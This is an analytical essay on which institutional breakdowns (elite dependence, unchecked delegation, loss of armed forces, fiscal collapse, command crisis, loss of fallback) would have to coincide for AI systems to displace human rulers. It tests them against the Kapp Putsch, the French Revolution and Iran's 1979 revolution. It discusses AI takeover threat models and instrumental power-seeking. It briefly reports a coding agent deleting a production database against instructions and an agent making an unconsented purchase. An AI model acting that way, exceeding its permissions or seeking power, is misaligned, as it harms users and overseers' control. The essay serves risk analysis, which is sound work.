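# Which institutional breakdowns would have to coincide for AI systems to displace human authority

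## What authority rests on, and why capability does not settle who rules

Authority is a recognised right to give binding orders, together with enough obedience to make those orders effective. Presidents, courts, tax offices and army commands all hold some authority, but they depend on others to obey. Soldiers have to march, clerks have to process forms, taxpayers have to pay and banks have to honour the payments. A very capable AI system could therefore still govern no one. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have asked for some years whether AI systems could come to make a society's binding decisions in place of people, and they usually start from what such systems will be able to do. Assessing that possibility also requires knowing which supports of human authority would have to fail, and in what combination, before AI systems could replace human rulers.

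In March 1920, rebels took Berlin but could not govern Germany from it. The German government had ordered a naval brigade of around 5,000 men to disband. The brigade belonged to the Freikorps, volunteer units that the government had recently used against left-wing revolutionaries. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order, and on the morning of 13 March the brigade occupied the government district. The regular army declined to stop it. Arnold Brecht, then an official in the Chancellery, gives one general's reason in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966): "The German army does not shoot at the German army." The cabinet fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, declared himself chancellor.

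Brecht remembered how bare the decrees of an earlier revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. He told Kapp's man that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left. The central bank refused to pay the putschists, according to GHDI, the online archive German History in Documents and Images, and by 15 March a general strike had stopped traffic and cut off electricity, gas and water. Kapp gave up on 17 March. Brecht credits the collapse equally to the shallowness of the venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior officials. He was one of those officials, so his view of their share should be treated with some caution, though GHDI gives them a similar role.

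### Authority, capability and displacement

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished between concepts that Kapp had confused. As *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) summarises him, power (*Macht*) is the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance, while *Herrschaft*, often translated as imperative control, is the probability that people will obey a command. Neither is the same as the formal right to issue the command. Authority, as defined above, needs both the right and the obedience. Kapp had power over a few streets, but very little obedience or formal right to command.

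Capability is what a system or group can do if nobody stops it. Discussions of AI often confuse it with the power that comes from holding an office. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. All three hold offices whose orders many people carry out. If they lost those offices, they would lose most of their ability to achieve their goals without becoming any less intelligent.

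Holders of authority are displaced when someone or something else comes to make the binding decisions and they cannot take that power back. The second condition matters because governments delegate all the time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that delegating to AI does not alone amount to disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, permanent disempowerment begins with a transfer of authority, continues with an erosion of human agency, and ends when there is no realistic way to restore it. They insist that each step needs its own evidence.

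*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects the idea that AI needs authority of this kind. It argues that the power of autonomous AI comes from neither law nor the state, and that it either rewires the state or bypasses it, except where the state is a customer. That may be right about where the power originates, but the paper also describes AI entering government because its makers promise efficiency, competitiveness and growth. Officials therefore have to buy it and give it work first, and at least at that stage they can still refuse.

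### Accidents, collapses and human coups

An AI accident differs from the displacement of human authority, though the two are easy to confuse. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two accidents. A coding system recently wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without consent for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases, people kept the right and the practical ability to stop using the system.

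In a state collapse, by contrast, central authority stops functioning, whether or not anyone replaces it. An AI system could help bring down a state by flooding its courts with fabricated evidence or disabling its power grid, without ruling anything afterwards. Conversely, AI could displace human authority and leave the state working well. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore list irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity.

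It is hardest to distinguish rule by AI from rule by people who use AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), also from Apollo Research, describes a coup in which a small group uses advanced AI systems to do what used to require many human conspirators. If the coup succeeds, humans still rule, but fewer of them. *The Authority Resolution Framework* would classify nearly every case as rule by people who use AI. It holds that an AI agent has no interest in consolidating authority for its own sake, so the real power moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent could seek power as a means to some other goal, and much of the literature on AI takeover rests on this possibility.

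### From powerful AI to powerless humans

Even if AI systems acquire a great deal of power, it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) considers a simple version: whenever one party gains power another loses it, AI systems will gain power, so humans will lose it. He shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, someone always loses. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without another losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while patients also benefit. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power-to, so the conclusion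 that humans will lose power does not follow without further premises.

Bales highlights ten of them:

- On goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven; some of these will have goals that span long periods and large scales; humans will lack the control needed to make those goals compatible with human flourishing; and the goals will reward seeking power.
- On the means to succeed: some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks; such systems will outnumber humans; and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
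- On the wider situation: there is a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to gain power over humans but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance; force will serve them better than peaceful cooperation; and they will seek power in settings where their gain is someone else's loss.

Radical disempowerment could follow without all ten claims being true, and their truth would not guarantee it. Bales considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

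He also separates three outcomes. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This is the closest of the three to displacement, though displacement can happen on a smaller scale, in one state or one ministry. Disenfranchisement need not involve hardship. In his most distant example, humans flourish on Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

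The premise that humans would hand over power voluntarily bears most directly on institutions. Bales mostly assumes AI empowerment in order to ask what would follow from it, so he says little about how the handover would happen or who could stop it partway. The six breakdowns below are an attempt to divide that premise into parts that can be tested against historical cases.

### What "loss of control" covers

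Policy documents often refer to "loss of control" but define it differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by the term. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They ranked those 12 by severity and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both.

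This classification has three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation, such as the database and shopping incidents, is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. Bounded loss of control does great harm and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain; eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this range. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and all four scenarios in this category end in human extinction.

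This scale measures damage, not who makes the decisions. An orderly transfer of every cabinet decision to an AI system might do no damage, and so would not appear on it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that puts human disempowerment outside their scope.

Their account of how control fails is more useful here. A "state of vulnerability" exists once a sufficiently capable system has, or could get, enough access, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something sets it off. People may create this state by deploying AI in critical settings under competitive pressure, or an AI system may create it by getting round its limits. The trigger is a malfunction, which can be either misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary fault. They expect most paths from a state of vulnerability to end eventually in loss of control,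 because nobody can rule out every fault over a system's whole service life.

Two things limit how far this carries over to authority. People may still be able to contain an inevitable fault, though that depends largely on the institutions around the system. Displacement also may not need a triggering event. A government could come to depend on a system that works exactly as intended and find, years later, that it can no longer do without it.

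*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control from the human side, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires being able to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinates or subsystems whose own goals fit the larger ones. A shepherd does not command each sheep, but he is in control so long as the dog brings the flock home. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The definition is so broad that missing a train counts as losing control, so it cannot by itself identify displacement. But it does supply a good test for the second half of the definition of displacement, which is whether the former rulers can still decide on something and get it done.

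### Six breakdowns

Political theorists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. An agent may have goals of its own, and most of what follows concerns principals who can no longer do anything about that.

1. Elite dependence: rulers cannot govern without a group or supplier whose goals they do not control. A restaurant with one cook who keeps the recipes in his head will find it hard to refuse him a raise.
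2. Unchecked delegation: administrative decisions pass to an agent whose work the rulers can no longer verify. A landlord who lives abroad signs whatever repair bills the letting agent sends.
3. Loss of coercive monopoly: the armed forces and police refuse orders, split, or answer to someone else. A nightclub owner tells the bouncers to remove a guest, and they side with the guest.
4. Fiscal breakdown: rulers lose control of the revenue that pays for administration and force. A sports club loses access to its bank account, and within a month the groundsman stops coming.
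5. Command crisis: people dispute who may give orders, as after a death, a defeat or a contested succession. The founder of a family firm dies without a will and the staff get opposite instructions from her two children.
6. Loss of fallback: no working alternative remains if the rulers dismiss the agent or switch it off. A shop that has thrown out its cash drawer sells nothing on the day the card reader fails.

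Mild versions of several of these breakdowns are already common in companies that use AI, and Chin and colleagues have collected examples. Three firms supplied an estimated 88% of the business market for access to large language models by late 2025, which is a mild form of elite dependence. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan from a generative AI tool. The four-stage approval process involved seven people, some of whom reportedly signed without opening the attachments. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce after its AI assistant took over two-thirds of customer-service chats. It then found that service had suffered and began hiring again, a fallback it still had because there were people to hire.

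The German government of 1920 suffered from the first and third breakdowns. It had relied on armed units whose aims it did not share, and its army would not fight them. Kapp tried to add the fifth by claiming the chancellorship, but few officials accepted his claim, and he never gained control of the money or the administration.

### Three routes

Knowing which institutions have failed does not explain how a new decision-maker takes over. The most familiar way is by force, when an armed group removes the rulers or makes them obey, as Egypt's slave-soldiers did to their masters in 1250. To do the same, an AI system would need to control weapons or the people who carry them.

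Rulers can also keep their titles while others come to make their decisions. Chinese emperors who approved what others had drafted ran this risk. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a modern form of it, in which AI gains legitimacy because people under pressure to save money and produce decisions that look neutral delegate their judgment to it. The paper calls the foundations of this legitimacy brittle because a conspicuous failure can damage both AI's apparent neutrality and its demonstrated efficiency. Authority lost this way may therefore be easier to recover than it looks, provided that somebody notices the failure and a fallback exists. Work on "gradual disempowerment" gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

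A supplier's takeover starts when a state depends on an outside organisation for something it cannot provide itself, as with the East India Company's troops in eighteenth-century Bengal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* sketches how this could happen with AI without anyone planning it. Governments come to rely on advanced systems for critical strategic operations, and the companies that control those systems accumulate political power. The new rulers would still be human. For AI systems to displace them, the companies would also have to lose control of the systems, and that would need separate evidence.

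### How to learn from a handful of cases

A condition is necessary for displacement if displacement never happens without it, and sufficient if displacement always follows from it, so the two require different evidence. For example, fiscal breakdown is not necessary if even one ruler lost power while still collecting taxes, and not sufficient if even one bankrupt ruler stayed in office.

Many causes act only in combination. Stix and colleagues use the example of a powder keg, where neither the powder nor the spark causes an explosion alone, and each is often present without one. Several different combinations may also lead to the same result. Six breakdowns, each either present or absent, give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Comparing so few cases can refute claims that a particular breakdown is sufficient or necessary, but it cannot establish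 a law. Statistical studies of political instability cover far more countries but have difficulties of their own. The comparison also requires judgement, for example about whether an army that hesitated counts as one that refused.

Explaining why authority collapses requires studying cases where it survived. Someone who studied only fallen governments would find that all of them had discontented generals, and might conclude that discontented generals bring governments down. They could discover the mistake only by looking at governments that had such generals and survived. During the Kapp Putsch, for example, the army refused to defend the government, but the government survived.

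Brecht compares the 1920 putsch with the early 1930s. In 1920 the putschists acted against the constitutional president, and most ministerial officials stood by him. When Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler became chancellor, the president himself had appointed them, and most officials again stood by the president. If Brecht is right, the same habit of obedience that defeated Kapp helped Hitler, because Hitler's government, unlike Kapp's, had a recognised right to command. Much else had changed in Germany by then, so the contrast suggests a cause but does not isolate it.

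## France, 1787 to 1789: fiscal crisis, elite revolt and popular uprising together

In July 1789 Louis XVI could not count on his army, and unlike the German government of 1920, he never recovered the power he lost. This was largely because he had already run out of credit and quarrelled with the nobles and judges through whom he governed, and he faced an elected assembly that claimed the right to decide on taxes.

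### How a deficit became a default

Kulok, in *The Problems of France in the 1780s*, puts the monarchy's 1788 income at 503 million livres and its spending at 632 million. Debt service took 50.5% of spending, about 319 million livres, or roughly 63% of income. The court and pensions, which many people blamed, took 5.7% of spending. Without debt service, the monarchy would have had a surplus of about 190 million livres. The total debt was 4,000 million livres, about eight years' income, and much of it came from wars.

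Jacques Necker, a Swiss banker who ran France's finances until 1781, borrowed to pay for the country's part in the American War of Independence. In 1781 he published the first public accounts of the royal finances, which showed a surplus because they left out the cost of the war. *World History*, an open textbook, calls the figures completely false, but readers concluded from them that nobody needed to pay more tax, which created a serious problem for Necker's successors.

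Charles Alexandre de Calonne, finance minister from 1783, increased spending and then proposed a land tax on all landowners, including nobles and clergy. The king depended on elites to enact it. By custom, a new tax took effect only after the parlements, high courts whose judges owned their posts, had registered it. Calonne expected the Parlement of Paris to refuse, so he persuaded Louis to call an Assembly of Notables, a body of princes, bishops, nobles and officials chosen by the king. He hoped its approval would embarrass the judges into registering the tax.

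The Notables met in February 1787 and rejected the plan. Some of them asked what had become of Necker's surplus. Others argued that only the Estates-General, an elected assembly of the whole kingdom that had last met in 1614, could agree to such a tax. Louis dismissed Calonne in April. The next minister, Loménie de Brienne, took a similar plan to the Parlement of Paris, which also refused and demanded the Estates-General. In May 1788 the government tried to strip the parlements of their power over legislation, and judges, nobles and townspeople protested in several provinces. On 8 August Brienne promised that the Estates-General would meet the following May. On 16 August the treasury suspended part of its cash payments and offered interest-bearing notes instead. Brienne resigned nine days later.

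The Crown had attacked the same courts before and won. In 1771 Louis XV's ministers exiled the Paris judges and set up new courts, which functioned until the king died in 1774 and his grandson brought the old judges back. The Crown depended on the judges about as much in 1771 as in 1788, but in 1788 it also needed new loans within weeks, and lenders were unwilling to trust a government that was fighting its own courts. Public opinion had also changed, so the need for loans may not fully explain the different outcome. Still, the comparison suggests that the king's dependence on elites became dangerous to him when he could no longer wait.

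### The summer of 1789

Necker returned and restored the parlements, and the Parlement of Paris promptly ruled that the Estates-General should meet as it had in 1614. The clergy, the nobles and the commoners (the Third Estate) would sit separately, and if each order cast one vote, the first two could always outvote the third. The clergy and nobles represented at most 5% of the population, according to *Social Causes of the Revolution*, an essay from the digital history centre CHNM. Crowds had cheered the judges in the summer, but by the autumn the judges had lost much of their popularity.

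The Estates-General opened on 5 May 1789 and deadlocked over voting. On 17 June the deputies of the Third Estate declared themselves the National Assembly. The same day they declared the existing taxes illegal because the nation had never consented to them, but said people should keep paying them for as long as the Assembly sat. They also placed the royal debt under the nation's protection. If Louis sent the deputies home, he would give taxpayers a reason to stop paying and his creditors a reason to panic. The deputies thus used the fiscal breakdown to open a command crisis between the Assembly and the king.

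Louis responded by ordering regiments to the Paris region and, on 11 July, dismissing Necker. Parisians went looking for weapons, and soldiers of the French Guards, who normally helped to police the capital, joined them. On 14 July some of these soldiers brought cannon to the attack on the Bastille, a royal fortress. Thousands of other troops stayed in their camp in the city because their commanders doubted that the soldiers would fight the crowd. The next day Louis told the Assembly that he would send the regiments away.

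Goldstone, an American sociologist whose theory comes up below, treated the loss of the army as a consequence of bankruptcy when he described the crises of the seventeenth century in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* (1988). In France the connection seems to have been less direct. The lack of money had forced the king to summon an assembly, and the assembly gave disaffected soldiers someone else to support. (Iran in 1978 and 1979 offers better evidence on why soldiers disobey.)

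Peasants had rioted over grain since the spring of 1789, after a bad harvest the year before. In the second half of July revolt spread through much of the countryside, and peasants attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed their lords. Many of the deputies owned land and had good reason to want order. But the only large force they could call on was the king's army, which could have closed the Assembly once it had dealt with the peasants. Instead of turning to the army, the deputies voted on the night of 4 August to abolish a long list of noble and clerical privileges.

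By August, four of the six breakdowns were plainly present: elite dependence, fiscal breakdown, a command crisis and the loss of the coercive monopoly. Loss of fallback was partial, because Louis found no substitute for the judges or the lenders but still had ministers and officials. Unchecked delegation is harder to find. Necker's accounts show how difficult it was to verify the royal finances, but no administrator used that difficulty to take over the king's decisions.

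### Skocpol's argument that two things had to coincide

The American sociologist Theda Skocpol compared France with Russia and China in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) to explain social revolutions. These rapidly change a society's class structure as well as its government, partly through revolt from below. She argued that they required "state breakdown" and peasant revolt to happen together. By state breakdown she meant that the central administration and army disintegrated, which is close to what the previous section called state collapse.

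Jack Goldstone's essay *Revolutions* sets out Theda Skocpol's reasoning step by step. A state competes with more advanced rivals but has too little revenue to keep up. Its leaders attack tax arrangements that benefit the elite. If the elite is independent enough, it resists and paralyses the government. If landlords relied on that government to keep order in their districts, peasants who already hated them can now act on that hatred. The French nobles and judges of 1787 and 1788 fit this account well, since they disabled the government that protected their own rents.

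She reached this conclusion using two methods of comparison that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had described. In the method of agreement, a researcher compares cases that have the same outcome but differ in most other ways, and looks for what they share. France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in the decades after 1911 had different religions, economies and revolutionary leaders, but in each the state broke down and peasants revolted.

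The method of difference compares similar cases with different outcomes to find what was missing. In Russia in 1905, after a lost war with Japan, peasants rose across much of the country, but most of the army stayed obedient and put the risings down. In 1917 the army fell apart. In England in the 1640s Charles I lost control of the state, but landlords kept control of the villages, no comparable peasant revolt followed, and the landed class survived. Skocpol also examined Prussia and Japan in the nineteenth century, where officials pushed through deep reforms because no landed class was strong enough to block them.

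These contrasts support her claim that neither condition was enough alone, but the claim is about social revolution, which is a bigger outcome than displacement. Charles I lost his authority, and then his life, without a peasant revolt. Her comparison therefore suggests that the breakdown of the state matters more than the uprising for displacing rulers, though in France the uprising made it much harder to restore the old order.

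### Goldstone's theory and the stress indicator

Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls wondering as a graduate student how governments with armies, bureaucracies and great wealth could lose control at all. By his account, Skocpol assumed that peasants and workers always had plenty of grievances and were waiting for a crisis. He thought that living standards had risen and fallen, and that revolt was much more likely in some periods than in others. He also wanted to know why revolutions came in clusters, as in the mid-seventeenth century and again around 1800.

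Goldstone's explanation was population growth. When population grows faster than harvests, food prices rise. Taxes at fixed rates lag behind prices while armies become larger and more expensive, so the ruler runs short of money and demands more taxes. Wealthy families produce more sons than there are official posts, and they split into factions over the posts and the new taxes. Meanwhile rents rise, wages fall, and young people crowd into the towns. England's population grew from just over 2 million around 1520 to more than 5 million in 1640, and its grain prices rose by roughly 500% between 1500 and 1650. He found the same pattern before the crises of the Ottoman Empire and Ming China, and little population growth in the calmer periods between the waves of revolution.

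He combined the three pressures in a Political Stress Indicator, written Ψ (the Greek letter psi). Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone (2017), in *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown to Improve Methods*, give it in this form, which Peter Turchin had modified from Goldstone's original of 1991:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- MMP, or mass mobilisation potential, is (1/w) × (urban population / total population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29). Here w is the relative wage, meaning the wage divided by GDP per head. It replaces the real wage that Goldstone had used.
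- EMP, or elite mobilisation potential, is (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of elites, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant. The term sN therefore stands for the posts available, and E/(sN) for the competition to get one.
- SFD, or state fiscal distress, is (Y/G) × D, where Y is state debt, G is GDP and D measures public distrust of the state.

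Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Each pressure starts at a normal level of 1.

| Situation | Fiscal distress | Elite competition | Mass mobilisation | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three double | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Two double, the state is nearly free of debt | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Fiscal distress alone rises eightfold | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Doubling all three pressures raises their product eightfold but only doubles their sum. One value near zero keeps the product low even if the others are high, which matches the idea that a solvent state can survive angry elites and hungry towns. But the last row has the same score as the second because one extreme pressure can raise the product as much as three moderate ones, so a high Ψ alone does not prove that the pressures coincided.

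Multiplying the components is also not evidence that they must coincide, because Goldstone built that assumption into the formula. The evidence has to come from timing. For England, he found that Ψ was low and stable before the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660 and then fell. Oscar Ortmans and colleagues calculated Ψ for Britain since 1960, and Goldstone reports that major political turmoil occurred only when several components were high. Mass mobilisation alone predicted strikes, protests and riots fairly well. He also argues that nineteenth-century European monarchies survived unrest more often than their predecessors because their finances were stronger. These findings are all consistent with his theory.

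However, they depend on many choices. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) rebuilt the indicator and note that some of its parts require modelling, extrapolation or an educated guess in place of direct data. The weights are also open to choice. Ortmans and colleagues suggested raising each component to a power that reflects its importance. If elite competition were squared, for example, doubling all three pressures would multiply Ψ by 16 instead of 8. Debt over GDP is also an imperfect measure of fiscal breakdown as defined here, because a government that had no debt but could not collect taxes would score zero.

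Even a good indicator measures only the pressure that can lead to a crisis. Turchin and colleagues distinguish changes that build up over years or decades from triggers that can start a riot within hours. Goldstone compares this to a geological fault, where people may know that stress is accumulating without knowing when the earthquake will come.

### Objections and replies

Scholars often sort theories of revolution into four generations. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, describes the first as a search for stages that every revolution passes through, and the second as a search for social strain, such as the gap between what people expect and what they get. The third, which includes Skocpol and Goldstone, focused on the structure of states and classes. The fourth, from the 1990s, shifted the focus to leaders, networks, ideas and the choices people make during a crisis.

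Skocpol's generation had a good case against earlier theorists, who explained revolutions by grievances. As the sociologist Rod Aya put it, "grievances no more explain revolutions than oxygen explains fires." But critics accused the structural theorists of leaving people out altogether. Skocpol had quoted with approval the line that "revolutions are not made; they come", though she had also told Goldstone, when he first proposed his thesis, that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure.

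The French case partly supports this objection. In *Was There a Solution to the Ancien Régime's Financial Dilemma?* (1989), the economic historian Eugene White argues that persistent peacetime deficits appeared only in the mid-1780s, after finance ministers had abandoned earlier reforms. He thinks a severe crisis in 1788 or 1789 would have been unlikely if they had kept to the earlier policies. Lawson (2015), in *Within and Beyond the ‘Fourth Generation’ of Revolutionary Theory*, adds that Louis XVI's limited reforms emboldened the parlements, the middle classes and the peasants. A structuralist can answer that reforming ministers kept losing their posts because powerful people opposed them, and that this power was part of the structure. That seems right about the obstacles to reform, but it does not explain why the king gave way when he did.

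The two sides are closer on ideology than they first appear. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin, defending Skocpol, says she denied only that any one group had deliberately brought the revolution about. Goldstone's *Revolutions* cites Mary Fulbrook's finding that Protestant movements became revolutionary where the state was already in conflict with its elites, as in England, while Prussia's rulers absorbed a similar movement and used it to support themselves. Lawson reports that Goldstone's later work lists shared narratives of resistance among the conditions for revolution, along with fiscal strain, alienated elites, popular anger and favourable international relations.

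Skocpol was also criticised for relying on a small number of cases. The political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the theory on nine Latin American countries and found that it failed. She also pointed out that France in 1789 was under no greater foreign threat than many of its neighbours, which is a problem for a theory that starts with international pressure. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz replied that the Latin American countries fell outside the theory's scope, and when they added new cases within its scope, the theory held up. Their defence limits where the theory applies, and Skocpol had already warned against extending her explanation mechanically to other settings.

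Robert Dix argued in 1983 that the revolutions in Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran depended less on peasants and more on urban uprisings. If so, revolutions do not always require peasant revolt. Goldstone's indicator fits these cases better because it defines mass mobilisation broadly and includes a larger urban population as a source of pressure.

Beissinger does not want to return to the third generation, but he thinks the fourth "threw the structural baby out with the bathwater". Fourth-generation scholars explained a great deal about how protest develops but less about why some governments were vulnerable to it. Lawson is harder on them and says they mostly added more variables and cases. Yet he draws from their work a condition that bears directly on displacement: a revolution cannot succeed while the state performs its core functions, its coercive apparatus stays intact and its elite remains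 united and loyal. Beissinger would treat such conditions as changing the odds, not as strictly necessary or sufficient.

### Who gained

*The French Revolution and the bourgeois nation* (Mann, 2013) summarises work by historians since the 1960s showing that the Revolution began as factional fighting within the old regime. The judges who demanded the Estates-General wanted to limit the king, but the National Assembly that grew out of the Estates-General abolished their courts in 1790. The men who took over the king's decisions were mostly lawyers and minor officials from the provinces. They had not run up the debt or blocked the land tax, and they commanded no troops when they met in May 1789. They inherited the deficit, and *The French Revolution and the Politics of Government Finance, 1770–1815* (White, 1995) describes how interest groups kept fighting over who should pay for it.

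In 1786, anyone estimating these deputies' strength would have put it close to zero, which would have been a poor guide to 1789. Estimates of AI systems' strength could mislead in the same way, because the systems might gain authority from a crisis they had neither planned nor caused. But the crisis alone did not give the deputies authority. Kapp had more soldiers in Berlin than they had at Versailles, yet he could not get a cheque honoured. The deputies had been chosen by voters and summoned by the king, and enough people believed them when they claimed the right to authorise taxes.

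## Iran, 1978 to 1979: a well-armed state whose army stopped obeying

Louis XVI lost his army after running out of money, but the shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, lost his despite having a great deal of money and spending much of it on the army. Eisenstadt's *Iran's Islamic Revolution* counts 413,000 men under arms, 1,870 tanks and 459 combat aircraft in 1978, and only Israel had more advanced forces in the region. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ARMY vi. Pahlavi Period* puts military spending at $1.16 billion in 1970 and $9.5 billion in 1976, a rise from 8.2% to 14.2% of national product. The SAVAK secret police and two other agencies watched everyone with the authority to make decisions, including the generals.

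Oil paid for most of this. Iran produced 6.05 million barrels a day before the strikes and exported more than any country except Saudi Arabia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*. A ruler with that income does not need judges to register a land tax, which is why some writers use oil states as a model for AI economies. In October 1978 a secret CIA analysis concluded that the shah would keep his throne for the foreseeable future, but he lost it about a hundred days later (Kurzman 2004, *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*).

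### Protests and strikes

On 7 January 1978 a newspaper published a government-inspired attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had led the religious opposition since 1963, mostly from exile. Police shot seminary students who protested in the city of Qom. Mourners gathered again forty days later, as custom required, and new deaths at these gatherings led to further rounds of mourning and protest. The protests had subsided by June, partly because many participants had become wary of violence, according to *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018). They resumed in August, when a cinema fire in Abadan killed more than 400 people. Many Iranians blamed the government, though the evidence points to Islamist militants. On 8 September, a day after the shah declared martial law, troops fired on a crowd in Tehran. Jafari puts the death toll of this "Black Friday" at 79, while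 Eisenstadt writes of hundreds.

The protests then spread to workplaces. Oil workers in Tehran asked for cheaper housing in September, and by November oil workers were also demanding an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. A strike by 37,000 of them cut output from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and cost the government about $60 million a day, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*. The industry employed about 2.3% of Iran's workers, or 4.5% with subcontractors, by the figures in Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Fewer than one worker in twenty could therefore stop most of the income that paid for the army.

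The shah appointed a military government on 5 November, and its troops briefly got many strikers back to work. In December, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the state oil company was starting to restore production when a new slowdown cut output by 2 million barrels a day. By the end of the month transport, postal and airline workers were on strike too, and Tehran had almost closed down.

Jafari argues that the shah had survived the mass demonstrations and that the oil strikes "paralyzed and fractured the state". This may slightly overstate the strikes' effect, because the first major mutiny came only weeks after the big November strike, probably too soon for lost revenue alone to explain it.

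### The army comes apart

Kurzman estimates that more than 10% of the population marched against the shah on 10 and 11 December. On the second day, conscripts at the Lavisan barracks in Tehran killed more than a dozen of their officers. Other mutinies followed, and commanders confined many units to barracks. Most of the shah's soldiers remained in the army, but his generals could no longer risk using them.

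Most conscripts were sons of peasants and the urban poor, and many sympathised with the crowds. So did many of the air force's warrant officers, who maintained its advanced equipment. The air force had extended their contracts against their will, which kept them from better-paid civilian jobs. The opposition tried to win all of them over. Demonstrators handed soldiers flowers, and gave deserters civilian clothes and the fare home. Khomeini issued religious edicts demanding that soldiers defect, and the opposition threatened to punish those responsible for killings. According to Small Wars Journal, the troops guarding the US ambassador limited contact with protesters to prevent defections.

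In a last attempt at compromise, the shah asked Shahpour Bakhtiar, a veteran of the opposition, to form a government. Bakhtiar agreed on condition that the shah leave the country. The general who ran martial law in Tehran resigned on 4 January 1979, and the shah flew to Egypt on the 16th. The head of the regency council he left behind resigned six days later to meet Khomeini. Khomeini returned on 1 February and on the 5th appointed his own prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, while Bakhtiar still held office. On 11 February, as opposition supporters looted the armouries, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met, declared the military neutral and ordered all troops back to base, which ended Bakhtiar's government. One of the generals' chief complaints at the meeting was that they could no longer rely on the army.

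Iran thus had a fiscal breakdown, a command crisis and a loss of the coercive monopoly. The shah's income fell because oil workers went on strike, whereas Louis's treasury failed after years of borrowing. Elite dependence also took a different form. The shah relied on technicians, including thousands of Americans, to run his oil industry and air force, but no court could veto his taxes. Unchecked delegation was absent, since he personally approved every promotion above the rank of major. Loss of fallback was partial, as he could still try a conciliatory cabinet, a military one and then one under Bakhtiar, but he found no lasting substitute for the strikers.

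### Why force depends on expectations

A soldier who refuses an order alone may face a firing squad, but his colonel can do little if the whole battalion refuses. Each soldier's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and the same is true of strikers and demonstrators.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this point. He wanted to explain why the revolutions in France, Russia and Iran surprised almost everyone and yet seemed inevitable afterwards. In his model, people hold a private view, x, on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and express a public view, y, which may differ. A person's satisfaction with a public position is

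V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the value of the rewards and punishments a person receives from others, and it rises as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, and it falls as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves the benefits of a new government out of the sum because one person's choice barely affects who governs. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of expected opposition at which it becomes better to stop pretending. People who dislike the government more have lower thresholds.

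Here are three invented groups of ten people. The numbers show how many others must already be protesting before each person will join.

| Group | Thresholds | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
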